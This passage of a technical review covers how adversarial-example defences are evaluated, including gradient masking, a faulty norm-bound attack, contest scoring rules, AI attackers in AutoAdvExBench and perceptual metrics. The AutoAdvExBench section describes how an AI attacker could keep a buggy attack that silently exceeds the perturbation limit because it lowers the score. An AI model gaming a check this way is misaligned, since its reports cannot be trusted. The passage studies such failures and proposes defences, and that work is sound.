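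They conclude that for any given attack, someone can build a defence that stops it and is still not robust, so no automated test can be sufficient. AutoAttack, the standard suite, had been run on four of the thirteen defences. On two of those four, it succeeded only partly, while the team's own attacks succeeded completely.

### RobustBench's entry rules

This is awkward for a leaderboard, which has to score many models in the same way and can't design a new attack for each. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) therefore restricted which models may enter *RobustBench*. A classifier must generally have non-zero gradients with respect to the image, involve no randomness, and not run an optimisation procedure while classifying.

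Each condition removes a common obstacle to standard attacks. A model that rounds its input has zero gradients almost everywhere. A random model has noisy gradients, and it may label the same picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so its robust accuracy is ill-defined. An optimisation loop makes the gradient extremely slow to compute. Croce and colleagues use the "uninteresting" defence as an example, and it would fail the first two conditions.

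The rules could exclude a defence that works. The organisers admit this possible bias and say they preferred reliable scores to open entry. They also run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the entrant's figure.

A model can satisfy all three conditions and still mask its gradients, so the organisers added a warning. AutoAttack runs three gradient-based attacks and then Square Attack, a random search that doesn't use gradients. An attack without gradients shouldn't do much better than attacks that use them, so if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than a further 0.2 percentage points, the program flags the result as unreliable.

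This warning was again based on k-winners-take-all, whose paper reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack reduced that to 18.5%, with Square Attack accounting for more than 10 points of the drop. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once reduced it to 7.4%. The 0.16% in the 2020 study may come from a differently trained copy, but it suggests that even 7.4% overstates the defence's robustness.

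In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-cleaning network in front of an ordinary classifier and trained only that network, very slowly and for at most one pass over the data. The combined model had no rounding, randomisation or gradient-blocking step. Yet PGD with 50 steps and five restarts lowered its accuracy by only a few points, while an adaptive attack succeeded nearly every time.

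Square Attack did find some of the errors. To stop it too, Boytsov and colleagues trained three such models and had the program pick one at random for each query. On CIFAR-10, the version with an adversarially trained classifier scored 90.8% under AutoAttack and 18.2% under an adaptive attack. The AutoAttack score is itself a reason to suspect the test, because it is far above RobustBench's best entry and about equal to the estimated human ceiling.

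RobustBench would have rejected the random trio under its rule against randomness. A researcher who runs AutoAttack independently has less protection. The program prints a warning about random models, but Boytsov and colleagues call it easy to miss, and the version of AutoAttack recommended for random models contains only gradient attacks. If someone forgets to switch a model out of training mode, it can keep dropping parts of the network at random, and its author could then report a very high score in good faith.

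Fixed attack suites are still the usual test. To save computing time, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used only three attacks from AutoAttack, on a quarter of the CIFAR test images. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. That error is small for familiar adversarially trained models, but we can infer little from it about how a fixed suite handles a new type of defence. Talluri reports that Li and colleagues found gradient masking at certain settings even in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training.

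### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

In a dispute that began in 2024, both sides made errors, one in testing a defence and the other in attacking it. That year Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed "Ensemble everything everywhere", the multi-resolution defence behind Fort's lecture demonstration. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions, adds noise to them, and feeds them to one network. It then takes a separate prediction from each of many layers in the network and combines these predictions with a rule called CrossMax. After rescaling the scores, CrossMax gives each class its third-highest score among the layers, so one or two fooled layers can't determine the answer by themselves.

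The defence's claimed robust accuracy at 8/255, without adversarial training, was 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. When an unbounded attack aimed at "cat" started from a blank image, it produced an image with the features of a cat. This unusual evidence suggested that attacks could follow the model's gradients and that gradient masking did not explain the high accuracy.

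In November 2024, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported an adaptive attack that brought the defence's accuracy close to zero. Fort tried to reproduce the result with code that tracked the size of the perturbation, but couldn't. In December he found that a mistake in the attackers' code was the reason, and they acknowledged it within days.

The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds, each starting from the picture that the last round had produced. Within a round, the program correctly limited every pixel value's change to 8 steps out of 255. But it measured that change from the start of the round, not from the original picture. With x₀ as the original and xₙ as the picture after round n, the code enforced

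$$\|x_n - x_{n-1}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon, \quad\text{which guarantees only}\quad \|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \le n\varepsilon$$

A pixel that starts at 100 may go up to 108 in the first round, which is correct. The second round treats 108 as the original value and allows 116, and the third allows 124. Correct code would have kept the pixel between 92 and 108 in every round. Fort reran the program and measured the growth.

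| Round | Most the faulty code allowed (steps of 255) | Largest change measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | within 8 |
| 2 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 3 | 24 | 23.6 |
| 4 | 32 | 30.54 |
| 20 | 160 | not reported |

One of the pictures that Fort published was changed by 83 steps and was visibly damaged. At 160 steps, the attacker could have replaced any picture with plain grey. The near-zero accuracy was therefore almost no evidence about the defence. The attackers broke the norm bound by mistake, since they believed they had kept to 8/255.

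Fort then ran a correctly bounded attack on a stronger version of the model and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He concluded that the defence kept meaningful robustness.

The attackers fixed their code and joined a second group that had been testing the same defence. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the model with the defence's public code and built up the attack in stages, all within the norm bound of 8/255.

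| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Also averaged over the defence's noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps, more averaging and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of this and a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The attack's largest single gain on CIFAR-10 came from replacing CrossMax with a simple average, computing the perturbation on that easier model and using it against the full defence. The resulting images worked better than images computed on the full defence itself, so CrossMax had mostly been hiding the gradient rather than making the model robust.

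Zhang and colleagues also checked the original evaluation with a test that has a known answer. They rebuilt the model's last layer so that every picture was certain to have a misclassified neighbour within the allowed distance, then ran the original attack on the rebuilt model. A sound attack should find such a neighbour every time. The original attack found one for only 60% of the pictures, which would have been a clear warning before publication.

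The revised attack used only 100 test images per dataset, so the 14% figure has a sampling error of about 7 points either way, but the fall from 48% is far too large to be chance. Fort's figure of more than 20% doesn't necessarily conflict with the 14%, since he tested a bigger model that the other team didn't have. He was right that the first attack was invalid, but his own figure is still less than half of the original claim. Many robust models produce cat-like perturbations, but so do this defence and an earlier one, ME-Net, which are both weak.

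### A separate checking script

As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues recommend separating the scoring from the attack, as they did for their revised PGD attack. The attack program saves its final pictures to disk and stops. A standalone script then loads those pictures, the original test data and the original defence, and computes the score.

The separation matters because the faulty program used the wrong picture as the original. Any check inside the same loop could have used that picture too and approved every round. A script that has only the saved pictures and the untouched dataset can't make this mistake. Before counting the labels, it needs to confirm that no picture is missing, that all pixel values are still in range, and that none differs from the dataset's by more than 8 steps.

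The accumulating error would not have helped a team in the MNIST challenge or the 2017 contest, because the organisers enforced the bound themselves. But researchers who test a defence for a paper usually write both the attack and the scoring.

An attack may leave the norm ball during its search, as long as the final image is inside. One of the revised attacks on the multi-resolution defence started with a budget of 3ε, then reduced it to 2ε and finally to ε. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* turns this idea into a general method, which outperformed AutoAttack on 105 robust models with a fraction of the computation. A final check is even more useful for such attacks, because they produce oversized perturbations on purpose and could return them if the step that brings them back within ε were missing.

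### When rounding defeats a proof

A certified defence doesn't depend on the strength of any attack, but its proof may assume exact arithmetic, while computers round their results. In single precision, a common number format for neural networks, the numbers that can be stored near 100,000,000 are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore gives 100,000,000 again, and subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A verifier and the running network can thus get different results from the same formula if they add its terms in a different order.

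Suppose a network is certified to score the correct label at least 0.000001 above every other label throughout the norm ball. If rounding errors in the network can add up to 0.00001, some image in the ball may still get the wrong label. An attacker would look for images where the certified margin is this small. A dishonest designer could also build in huge numbers that cancel out in exact arithmetic but not in the computer's rounded arithmetic, so that the network passes verification but behaves differently in use.

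The remedy is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and subtract it from the lead before issuing the certificate. This would change very little for a network with large leads. Even if the mathematics is sound, ordinary programming errors in the verifier can make a certificate wrong. Talluri summarises SoundnessBench, a test by He and colleagues that revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

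Rounding causes a milder problem in the checking script. When a program adds 8/255 to a pixel value and later subtracts the original, the result can exceed 8/255 by less than a ten-millionth, so a strict comparison would reject a valid picture. Comparing whole-number pixel values with a limit of 8 avoids this.

### AI systems as attackers

If every new defence needs its own attack, testing is limited by the number of people skilled enough to write attacks. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write them. They searched more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got 51 implementations to run. They added 24 exercises from a self-study course, which implement similar defences in clean, readable code.

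The AI system receives the defence's code, a perturbation limit and 1,000 pictures, and must return 1,000 altered pictures. The L∞ limit is 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An attack succeeds if it pushes the defence's accuracy below half of its accuracy on clean pictures, which means below 45% for a defence that gets 90% of clean pictures right.

The first results appeared in March 2025. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) added stronger attackers that July. All the single models in the table come from the AI company Anthropic.

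| Attacker | Exercise defences broken | Real-world defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of AI agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty in attacking real defences was ordinary software work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A one-step attack worked on 13 and a full PGD attack on 11. No model tested in March broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Gradient masking also stopped the AI systems. When a gradient existed but gave no useful direction for an attack, they never found the right fix, although researchers have known several since 2018.

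These scores are old for this field. *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, the benchmark's public log, lists no attacker newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much stronger models have appeared since Opus 4. Current systems would probably break considerably more defences, but they may never reach 100%, because a truly robust defence can't be broken within the limit. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 model would count as unbroken against any known attack, since its robust accuracy of 73.71% is more than half of any possible clean accuracy.

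The benchmark's designers call its results mechanically verifiable, because a program can compute the defence's accuracy on the returned pictures. That accuracy doesn't show whether the pictures stay within the perturbation limit. The main text of the March paper states the limit but doesn't describe a check for it. Whoever runs the benchmark could easily check, because they have both the original and altered pictures and can compare them without looking at the attack code.

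Such a check matters more here than in a paper written by people, because the AI system revises its attack repeatedly and keeps whatever lowers the accuracy. An error like the one in the 20-round attack lowers accuracy a lot, so the system would keep it over a correct attack that makes slower progress. With a separate check at the end, pictures changed by more than the norm bound allows would fail, and the system would have to look for a perturbation inside the norm ball.

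## Did the norm bound steer research, and what happened when it was removed?

A rule steers research if people would have done different work without it. We can't observe what researchers would have done without the 2017 contest, so the evidence is indirect. If they kept the contest's norm bounds after the reasons for them had gone, that would suggest steering. It would be stronger evidence if the same people built different attacks once a contest scored them differently. Researchers sometimes have a good reason to keep an old bound, though, because a new attack can only be compared with an older one at the same bound.

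### How 16/255 became the standard budget

The 2017 contest used four L∞ budgets, but only the largest, 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, came into wide use. By September 2018, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* was calling 16 the standard size of a norm ball.

Researchers still test transfer attacks with the contest's settings. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred of these attacks and tested them at 16/255, "following common practice", on the 1,000-picture benchmark from the contest. Their non-targeted attacks took ten steps of 1.6/255, the same number and size of steps as TSAIL's winning momentum attack. Dai and colleagues used the same pictures, budget and steps for their main results, even though they argue against judging attacks at a single budget.

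The original reason for using ten steps may no longer apply, since TSAIL had to meet a time limit and researchers today don't. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) also keeps the ten steps, along with TSAIL's decay factor of 1. The paper describes the benchmark pictures as part of ImageNet's 2012 dataset, although the contest's organisers had collected new ones. This suggests that researchers copy the set-up from each other's papers without checking the original source.

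The shared settings have been useful because attacks would be hard to compare if each team had chosen its own budget. On the 13 models that Wang, Ge and colleagues tested, the momentum attack had an average success rate of 38.3%. Two later attacks, AI-FGTM and PC-I-FGSM, averaged 36.3% and 38.3%, so neither was an improvement.

The budget has also spread from image classifiers to language models that accept pictures. *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (2026) attacks GPT-5 and other commercial systems using the 2017 pictures and a budget of 16/255. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests four budgets against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. The average success rate was 4.0% at 4/255, 28.3% at 8/255, 60.0% at 16/255 and 80.0% at 32/255. The paper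 uses 16/255 as its default and describes 32/255 as far above what the field conventionally regards as imperceptible.

Judging by those figures, teams had a reason besides habit to keep 16/255. If a team moved to 8/255, its reported success rate would fall by more than half, while its rivals kept reporting results at 16/255.

The convention is not universal. *Forbid Your Attention* (2026) attacks similar commercial models with a budget of 8, and *Frame the adversary* (2026) uses 4/255 on ImageNet. In work on adversarial training, *SORA* (2026) uses 8/255 for most datasets, "similar to all previous works", but lowers it to 3/255 for greyscale tissue images to keep the changes imperceptible and avoid altering the true label.

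Some researchers have dropped the norm bound but still use the same test images. *IDATA* (2026) presents an attack that uses an image generator and has no norm bound, but its main test is still on the same 1,000-image benchmark.

### Rewarding the smallest change

The Adversarial Vision Challenge, held with the same conference in 2018, set no fixed limit on how much a picture could be altered. Under the rules described in *Adversarial Vision Challenge* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2020), attack programs could show a model up to 1,000 altered versions of each picture and saw only the labels it gave them. They then had to return a misclassified picture as close as possible to the original in L2 distance.

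An attack a received the score

$$\text{score}_a = \mathrm{median}\left\{\|x^*_{a,m} - x\|_2 \;:\; x \in S,\; m \in M_5\right\}$$

where S is the set of test pictures, M₅ the five best defences and x*ₐ,ₘ the altered picture that the attack found against defence m. Lower was better. For defences, the organisers took the smallest perturbation that any of the five best attacks had found for each picture. The median of these was the defence's score, and higher was better.

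Unlike the 2017 rules, this scoring rewarded smaller perturbations, but because it used the median, a team could neglect almost half of the cases without hurting its score. If an attack's perturbations have sizes 1, 2, 3, 8 and 20, its score is 3, and shrinking the 20 to 9 makes no difference.

The score closely matched a measure that three of the organisers had used for their own attack. Their paper, *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), presented the Boundary Attack and judged it by median squared L2 distance. The attack starts from a picture that the model labels wrongly, such as a photograph of something else. It takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the model's answer is still wrong. Repeating this moves the picture along the border between two labels until it is close to the original. The attack normally needs hundreds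 of thousands of queries, so the contest's limit of 1,000 favoured teams that could guess better steps.

The challenge drew 352 participants to the defence track, 96 to the non-targeted attack track and 63 to the targeted attack track. Most of the leading attacks that Brendel and colleagues describe built on the Boundary Attack or resembled it. JeromeR, which won the non-targeted track, used its own networks to compute promising directions, searched along each one for the point where the target model's label changed, and refined the best result with a Boundary Attack.

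Second place went to Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong of Tsinghua University. Dong was the lead author of TSAIL's paper on the momentum attack, which pushes many pixel values to the limit. For the new contest, he and Cheng built an attack that gradually shrinks the perturbation. It draws a random pattern on a 10 by 10 grid, so it searches over 300 numbers instead of 12,288. It then enlarges the pattern to 40 by 40 pixels and adds it to the middle of the 64 by 64 picture, where the main object usually is.

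One researcher entered both contests and built very different attacks for them, which is the closest thing to a test of whether the norm bound steered research. The 2018 rules also let attackers query the models, so some of the difference would probably have appeared even with a fixed norm bound.

Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018) said outright in *Guessing Smart* that the earlier contest had influenced their attack. Most of the winning defences of 2017 filtered out fine-grained noise, so the team drew its random steps from Perlin noise, the smooth texture that Co and colleagues had also used, and came second in the targeted track. In their own tests on ImageNet, smooth noise raised the Boundary Attack's success rate from 33% to 57% after 15,000 queries, and two further changes raised it to 85%. The 2017 defences influenced this attack directly, and the norm bound did so only indirectly.

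Brunner and colleagues still defined success with a norm bound. They counted an attack as successful if the L2 norm of its change to the picture was below 25.89, which is the norm of changing every value in a 299 by 299 colour picture by 0.05.

The top three defences also kept norm bounds, using adversarial training with a limit on the training perturbations. The second-placed team used a budget of 4 for PGD, and the third capped the L2 norm at 2.0. Adversarial training needs such a limit even if the contest has none. TRADES came first, and its paper, *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), reports that it beat the runner-up by 11.41% in mean L2 distance.

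Small changes were rewarded, but even the smallest change that fools a strong defence can be easy to see. Brendel and colleagues show the smallest non-targeted perturbations that the winning attacks found against these defences. The perturbations to images of a lighthouse and a bus were clearly visible, though not large enough to mislead people. The smallest targeted perturbations were larger, and some contained dog faces or parts of a pizza.

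### Birds against bicycles

In September 2018, Google Brain announced a contest with no measure of distance. *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018) argued that real attackers often don't limit themselves to small modifications. Defenders would submit a model that labels a picture "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers would get full access to the model and could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle, including a new photograph or a computer rendering.

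A single confident mistake would break a defence. The first defence to last 90 days unbroken would win half the prize pool, and the other half would go to attackers.

Without a norm bound, the organisers could not assume that an altered picture kept its old label, so they planned to have at least three people judge each one. A picture would count only if every judge was sure that it contained a bird or a bicycle, but not both. The object also had to be real, complete, unobstructed and large enough to fill half the picture.

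This rule would have dealt with the problem of the goldfinch and the pineapple. The judges would have labelled the picture as submitted, so if an attacker had turned a bird into a bicycle, the correct label would have been "bicycle". But the rule would also have excluded many fair tests. For example, the judges would have had to reject a picture of a bird partly hidden by a branch, even though people easily recognise the bird and a model might not.

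Allowing models to abstain created another gap. To qualify, a model had to be correct on 80% of a secret set of clean pictures, and it could abstain on everything else. A model that answered only when a picture looked very typical could have won the prize and still been useless for birds in unusual settings. The organisers explicitly allowed this, so it would not have been gaming. They wanted a model that made no confident mistakes, even if it often gave no answer.

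They also expected the rules to have flaws they had not noticed. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, they asked readers for any corner cases that would let a team "cheat" and win without following the spirit of the contest. A review board could withhold prizes, overrule the judges and hear appeals. Before paying the defender's prize, it would check every picture the judges had rejected. This contest would have depended on people's judgement at several points, whereas the norm-bounded contests relied mostly on code to enforce their rules.

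The same paper estimates what share of all possible pictures lies inside the norm balls around ImageNet's test pictures. It assumes 229 by 229 pixels, 256 possible values per pixel, at most 32 values per pixel within a budget of 16, and 40,152 test pictures. These inputs give

$$40152 \times \left(\frac{32}{256}\right)^{229^2} = 40152 \times 8^{-52441} \approx 10^{-47354}$$

The paper's figure of 10⁻⁴⁴⁹⁴ does not follow from its own inputs. Neither that figure nor a corrected one is much of an argument against norm bounds, because nearly all possible pictures are random static, which no judge would accept as a bird or a bicycle.

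The prize phase apparently never took place. The organisers wanted to wait until someone had beaten the warm-up's fixed attacks. A version of TRADES scored at least 95% on each of them in January 2019, and an entry by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato scored 100% on all of them that December. The organisers said they were checking this entry and preparing to launch the full contest in a status note that Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates to April 2020.

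In November 2025, the front page of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* code repository still carried that announcement. A listing from February 2026 shows that the code was last changed on 17 September 2020. The front page doesn't explain the delay. Cost may have played a part, since the contest needed judges, a review board and prize money for as long as it ran, while checking a norm bound takes only a short script.

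As a result, the contest designed to move beyond norm balls never got past a warm-up in which two of the three attacks stayed inside them. Nobody found out whether unanimous judges and a review board would have worked against teams competing for money.

### Entrants who put the norm bound back

A contest with no norm bound ran in 2021 on a platform owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Entrants had to fool models they could not inspect. Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) wanted attacks that make large, visible changes to a picture without changing what people recognize in it. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition*, they report 3,007 submissions from about a hundred teams.

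In the first two stages, a program gave each entry the score

$$100 \times A \times \sqrt{1 - \frac{\min(\text{FID},\,200)}{200}} \times \sqrt{1 - 2\,(L - 0.2)}$$

A is the share of pictures that fooled the models. FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, uses a neural network's features to compare the set of altered pictures with the clean set, and it rises as the two sets look less alike. L is the LPIPS, a network-based score of how different a picture looks from its original. LPIPS values below 0.2 count as 0.2, and values above 0.7 count as 0.7. The organisers included LPIPS mainly to stop teams from submitting ready-made adversarial pictures from the internet.

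Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of pictures, with an FID of 50 and an LPIPS of 0.3. It scores 100 × 0.8 × 0.87 × 0.89, or about 62. An attack that makes larger changes and succeeds every time, but has an FID of 100 and an LPIPS of 0.5, scores only 45. The formula thus penalised the large, visible changes that the organisers had asked for.

Teams had to do well on this formula before any human judge saw their pictures. The ten teams with the best second-stage scores reached the final, and the organisers' experts chose ten more from the lower ranks. The finalists' programs then attacked 5,000 new pictures, and five people compared each successful result with its original. If most of them thought the picture no longer showed the same thing, it scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its average quality mark out of five, divided by five, so the maximum total was 5,000.

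| Team | Stage 1: success, score | Stage 2: success, score | Final | Limit on changes (0 to 255 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom | 87.0%, 82.0 | 82.8%, 74.9 | 2210 | L∞, chosen per picture from 4 to 64 |
| GoodAdv | 46.1%, 42.4 | 76.0%, 57.3 | 2114 | No norm bound stated |
| DemiguiseWoo | 92.8%, 84.7 | 76.6%, 63.3 | 1861 | Penalties on LPIPS and squared pixel change |
| Advers | 95.1%, 87.8 | 80.0%, 66.3 | 1816 | L∞ of 32 |
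| fangzheng00 | 78.3%, 71.2 | 80.0%, 56.4 | 1805 | L∞ of 16 |

Three of the top five teams set an explicit L∞ limit, although the contest did not require one. A fourth, DemiguiseWoo, set no explicit limit but moved each pixel value by at most 0.36 in each of 45 rounds and 0.072 in each of five more. No value could therefore change by more than 16.6, which is close to the old limit of 16.

GoodAdv instead split each picture into coarse and fine detail with a Fourier transform and made most of its changes in the fine detail, which people notice less. The team said that even changes within a budget of 16 could spoil how a picture looked.

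The human judging seems to have influenced some choices. AdvRandom tried perturbation budgets of 4, 6, 8, 12, 16, 32 and 64 in turn and stopped once the attack worked on a separate set of networks. Images that were easy to attack therefore changed only slightly, though smaller changes would not have improved the team's score under the 2017 rules. Advers dropped momentum because it made the perturbations easier for people to see.

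If AdvRandom's figures are right, GoodAdv came second mainly because its final attack succeeded so often. The organisers say it came second, despite its low machine scores, because most of its pictures had good visual quality. A team's average quality mark is its final score divided by 1,000 times its success rate. AdvRandom reports a mark of 2.85 for itself and 2.3 for the "runner-up", which could mean either GoodAdv or the team with the second-best quality mark. The second reading is possible because the final score and success rate of fangzheng00 also give 2.3. Either way, GoodAdv averaged no more than about 2.3, so it must have fooled the models on roughly 92% of pictures or more to reach its final score of 2,114.

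Both habit and incentive could explain why so many teams returned to the L∞ norm. Every team in the top five except GoodAdv built its attack from methods that researchers had developed for L∞ budgets, such as momentum and input diversity. Habit is the simplest explanation for fangzheng00, which used the familiar bound of 16 without giving a reason. Advers tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and chose L∞ perturbations because they had "a higher machine score". AdvRandom's members gave a third reason, which was that they wanted the smallest change that would work but nobody had a precise mathematical measure of what people perceive.

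## Can a better measure of similarity replace the norm?

Researchers have proposed several similarity measures of the kind AdvRandom's members lacked, and some contests now use them to score entries. The best of these predict what people notice more accurately than norms do, but an attacker can optimise against them too.

### What a perfect distance would have to do

Tramèr and colleagues define what it would take for a distance to match human labels exactly. A distance is aligned with human labels if every picture is closer to all pictures with its own label than to any picture with a different one. For all pictures x, x₁ and x₂,

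$$O(x_1) = O(x) \ \text{and}\ O(x_2) \ne O(x) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2)$$

The usual norms fail this test. A thin upright 3 and a thick slanted 3 can be further apart in L2 than a 3 and an 8 that differ by two short strokes.

Tramèr and colleagues prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as building a classifier that always agrees with people. Someone with an aligned distance could take one labelled picture of each digit and give any new digit the label of the closest picture. The picture with the matching label is always closer than the other nine, so the answer is always right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting it to 0 when two pictures get the same label and to 1 when they don't. Contest organisers who had an aligned distance would therefore already have the classifier that the contest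 was meant to encourage.

The lemma doesn't rule out a distance that improves on L2 by putting fewer pairs in the wrong order. It also concerns the order of all possible pictures, whereas a contest only needs a sensible limit around each test picture. A tiny norm bound already keeps every label intact, but it excludes most harmless changes. A limit that allowed every picture with the original label and no others would again amount to a classifier, because checking whether a picture was allowed would reveal whether its label had changed. If the bound is meant to keep changes invisible, the lemma doesn't apply, because it concerns labels rather than what viewers notice.

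### How SSIM and LPIPS work

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness, contrast and structure of two pictures, usually patch by patch. The formula in *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on a black-box attack, amounts to one fraction for brightness multiplied by another for contrast and structure:

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_1\mu_2 + C_1}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+C_1} \times \frac{2\sigma_{12} + C_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+C_2}$$

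Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the two patches, and σ₁² and σ₂² are their variances. σ₁₂ is their covariance, which is high when the patches are bright and dark in the same places. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical patches score 1.

On a fairly smooth grey patch with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 10 (on the 0 to 255 scale), brightening every pixel by 30 leaves the variance and covariance unchanged and gives an SSIM of 0.98. Moving each pixel up or down by 30 at random raises the variance from about 100 to about 1,000 and gives an SSIM of about 0.2, although the two changes are equal under all four norms. On a busier patch, with a standard deviation of 60, the same random noise gives an SSIM of 0.89, because noise is harder to see over texture and SSIM reflects this. But SSIM compares pixels in the same position, so a small shift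 of the image can lower it a lot.

LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from the two pictures. The program feeds both to a trained classifier and records the outputs of several layers. It rescales these so that no position or layer dominates, joins them into one long list φ(x), and measures

$$d(x_1,x_2) = \|\phi(x_1)-\phi(x_2)\|_2$$

LPIPS is therefore also an L2 norm, but of differences in features such as edges and textures rather than in pixels. The original version weights the features to fit human judgements of similarity.

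### How well the scores predict what viewers see

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested these measures against the judgments of people recruited online. Participants saw an original photograph and an attacked version for one second each, in random order with a quarter-second blank between them, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack, including warps and colour changes, at three strengths each, and collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs. Participants called identical pictures different only 4.1% of the time.

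LPIPS computed with AlexNet, an early image classifier, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. The L2 norm did worse than even LPIPS computed with an untrained network. Changes that people found about equally visible had similar sizes under LPIPS but very different sizes under the norms.

The correlation of 0.94 was calculated from averages, one for each attack at each strength. It shows that LPIPS is good at predicting which kinds of attack people notice more, but not that it can predict whether they will notice a particular altered picture. A contest needs predictions for particular pictures because it accepts or rejects them one at a time. Most of the attacks in the study also were not designed to keep LPIPS low, whereas contestants would try to keep it low if the rules limited it.

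### Training against LPIPS

Laidlaw and colleagues also used LPIPS for adversarial training, searching all pictures within a certain LPIPS distance of the original instead of those within a norm ball. They tested the resulting models on a 100-class part of ImageNet. The "all five" column gives the share of pictures that a model classified correctly under every one of five attacks: L∞, L2, warping, recolouring and changes inside the JPEG format.

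| Trained against | Clean accuracy | L∞ attack | All five attacks | Strongest LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| LPIPS, from the model's own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
| LPIPS, from AlexNet's features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Training against LPIPS more than doubled the best result on the five attacks without using any of them. On CIFAR-10, an LPIPS-trained model scored 27.8% on four attacks, while a model trained directly on those attacks scored 21.4%. But the LPIPS-trained model's accuracy on clean pictures was 12 points lower. In an L∞ contest, both LPIPS-trained models would have placed about 10 points behind the L∞-trained one.

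The last column is less encouraging. Laidlaw and colleagues' strongest attack limited LPIPS instead of a norm, and it left the best model with 2.4% accuracy on ImageNet and 9.8% on CIFAR-10. In a contest with that limit, nearly every defence would start with accuracy close to zero, so it would be hard to tell good defences from bad ones.

A contest with an LPIPS limit would also be harder to run. The organisers of the 2017 contest could clip any oversized perturbation back into the norm ball, but a program can only approximate the nearest picture within an LPIPS limit. Organisers could still compute each picture's LPIPS distance from the original and reject any picture above the limit. They would need to specify the network and its settings in advance, because a different network gives different distances.

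### Attacks on the measure itself

If a neural network measures similarity, an attacker can try to fool that network as well as the classifier. The attacker looks for a picture that people see as different but that has almost the same features, which is an invariance attack on the measure. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) states that all neural distances are open to attack and cites several studies in support.

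*R-LPIPS* (2023) presents a version of LPIPS hardened against such attacks and uses it to retest Laidlaw and colleagues' LPIPS-trained CIFAR-10 model. The model had some resistance to attacks limited by ordinary LPIPS but was highly vulnerable to attacks limited by the hardened version. The comparison is hard to interpret, though, because the same numerical limit may allow more visible changes under one version than under the other.

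In a clearer example, Kuznetsov, Aistov and Koroteev (2025), in *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations*, attacked VMAF, a learned score of picture quality widely used in the video industry. Changing each pixel by at most one step out of 255 raised the score by up to 10 points. High-quality pictures normally score 85 to 95, but with the usual cap of 100 switched off, an altered picture reached 134 with an RMSE of about 2.5 steps. People would hardly notice the change and wouldn't consider it a large improvement.

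The VMAF score also rose when the picture got worse. With an RMSE of about 8, some altered pictures had very high VMAF scores despite noticeable flaws. Kuznetsov and colleagues then started from random noise and adjusted it to raise its VMAF score against a reference picture, which produced a poor copy of the reference. VMAF is a different measure from LPIPS, so these numbers don't carry over, but a contest that rewarded any learned score would give entrants the same incentive to game it.

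### A limit that depends on direction

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called projected displacement, which needs no neural network. They observe that moving an image a long way in pixel space can be harmless in one direction but change its label in another. A change therefore scores higher on their measure the further it moves the image towards pictures of another class.

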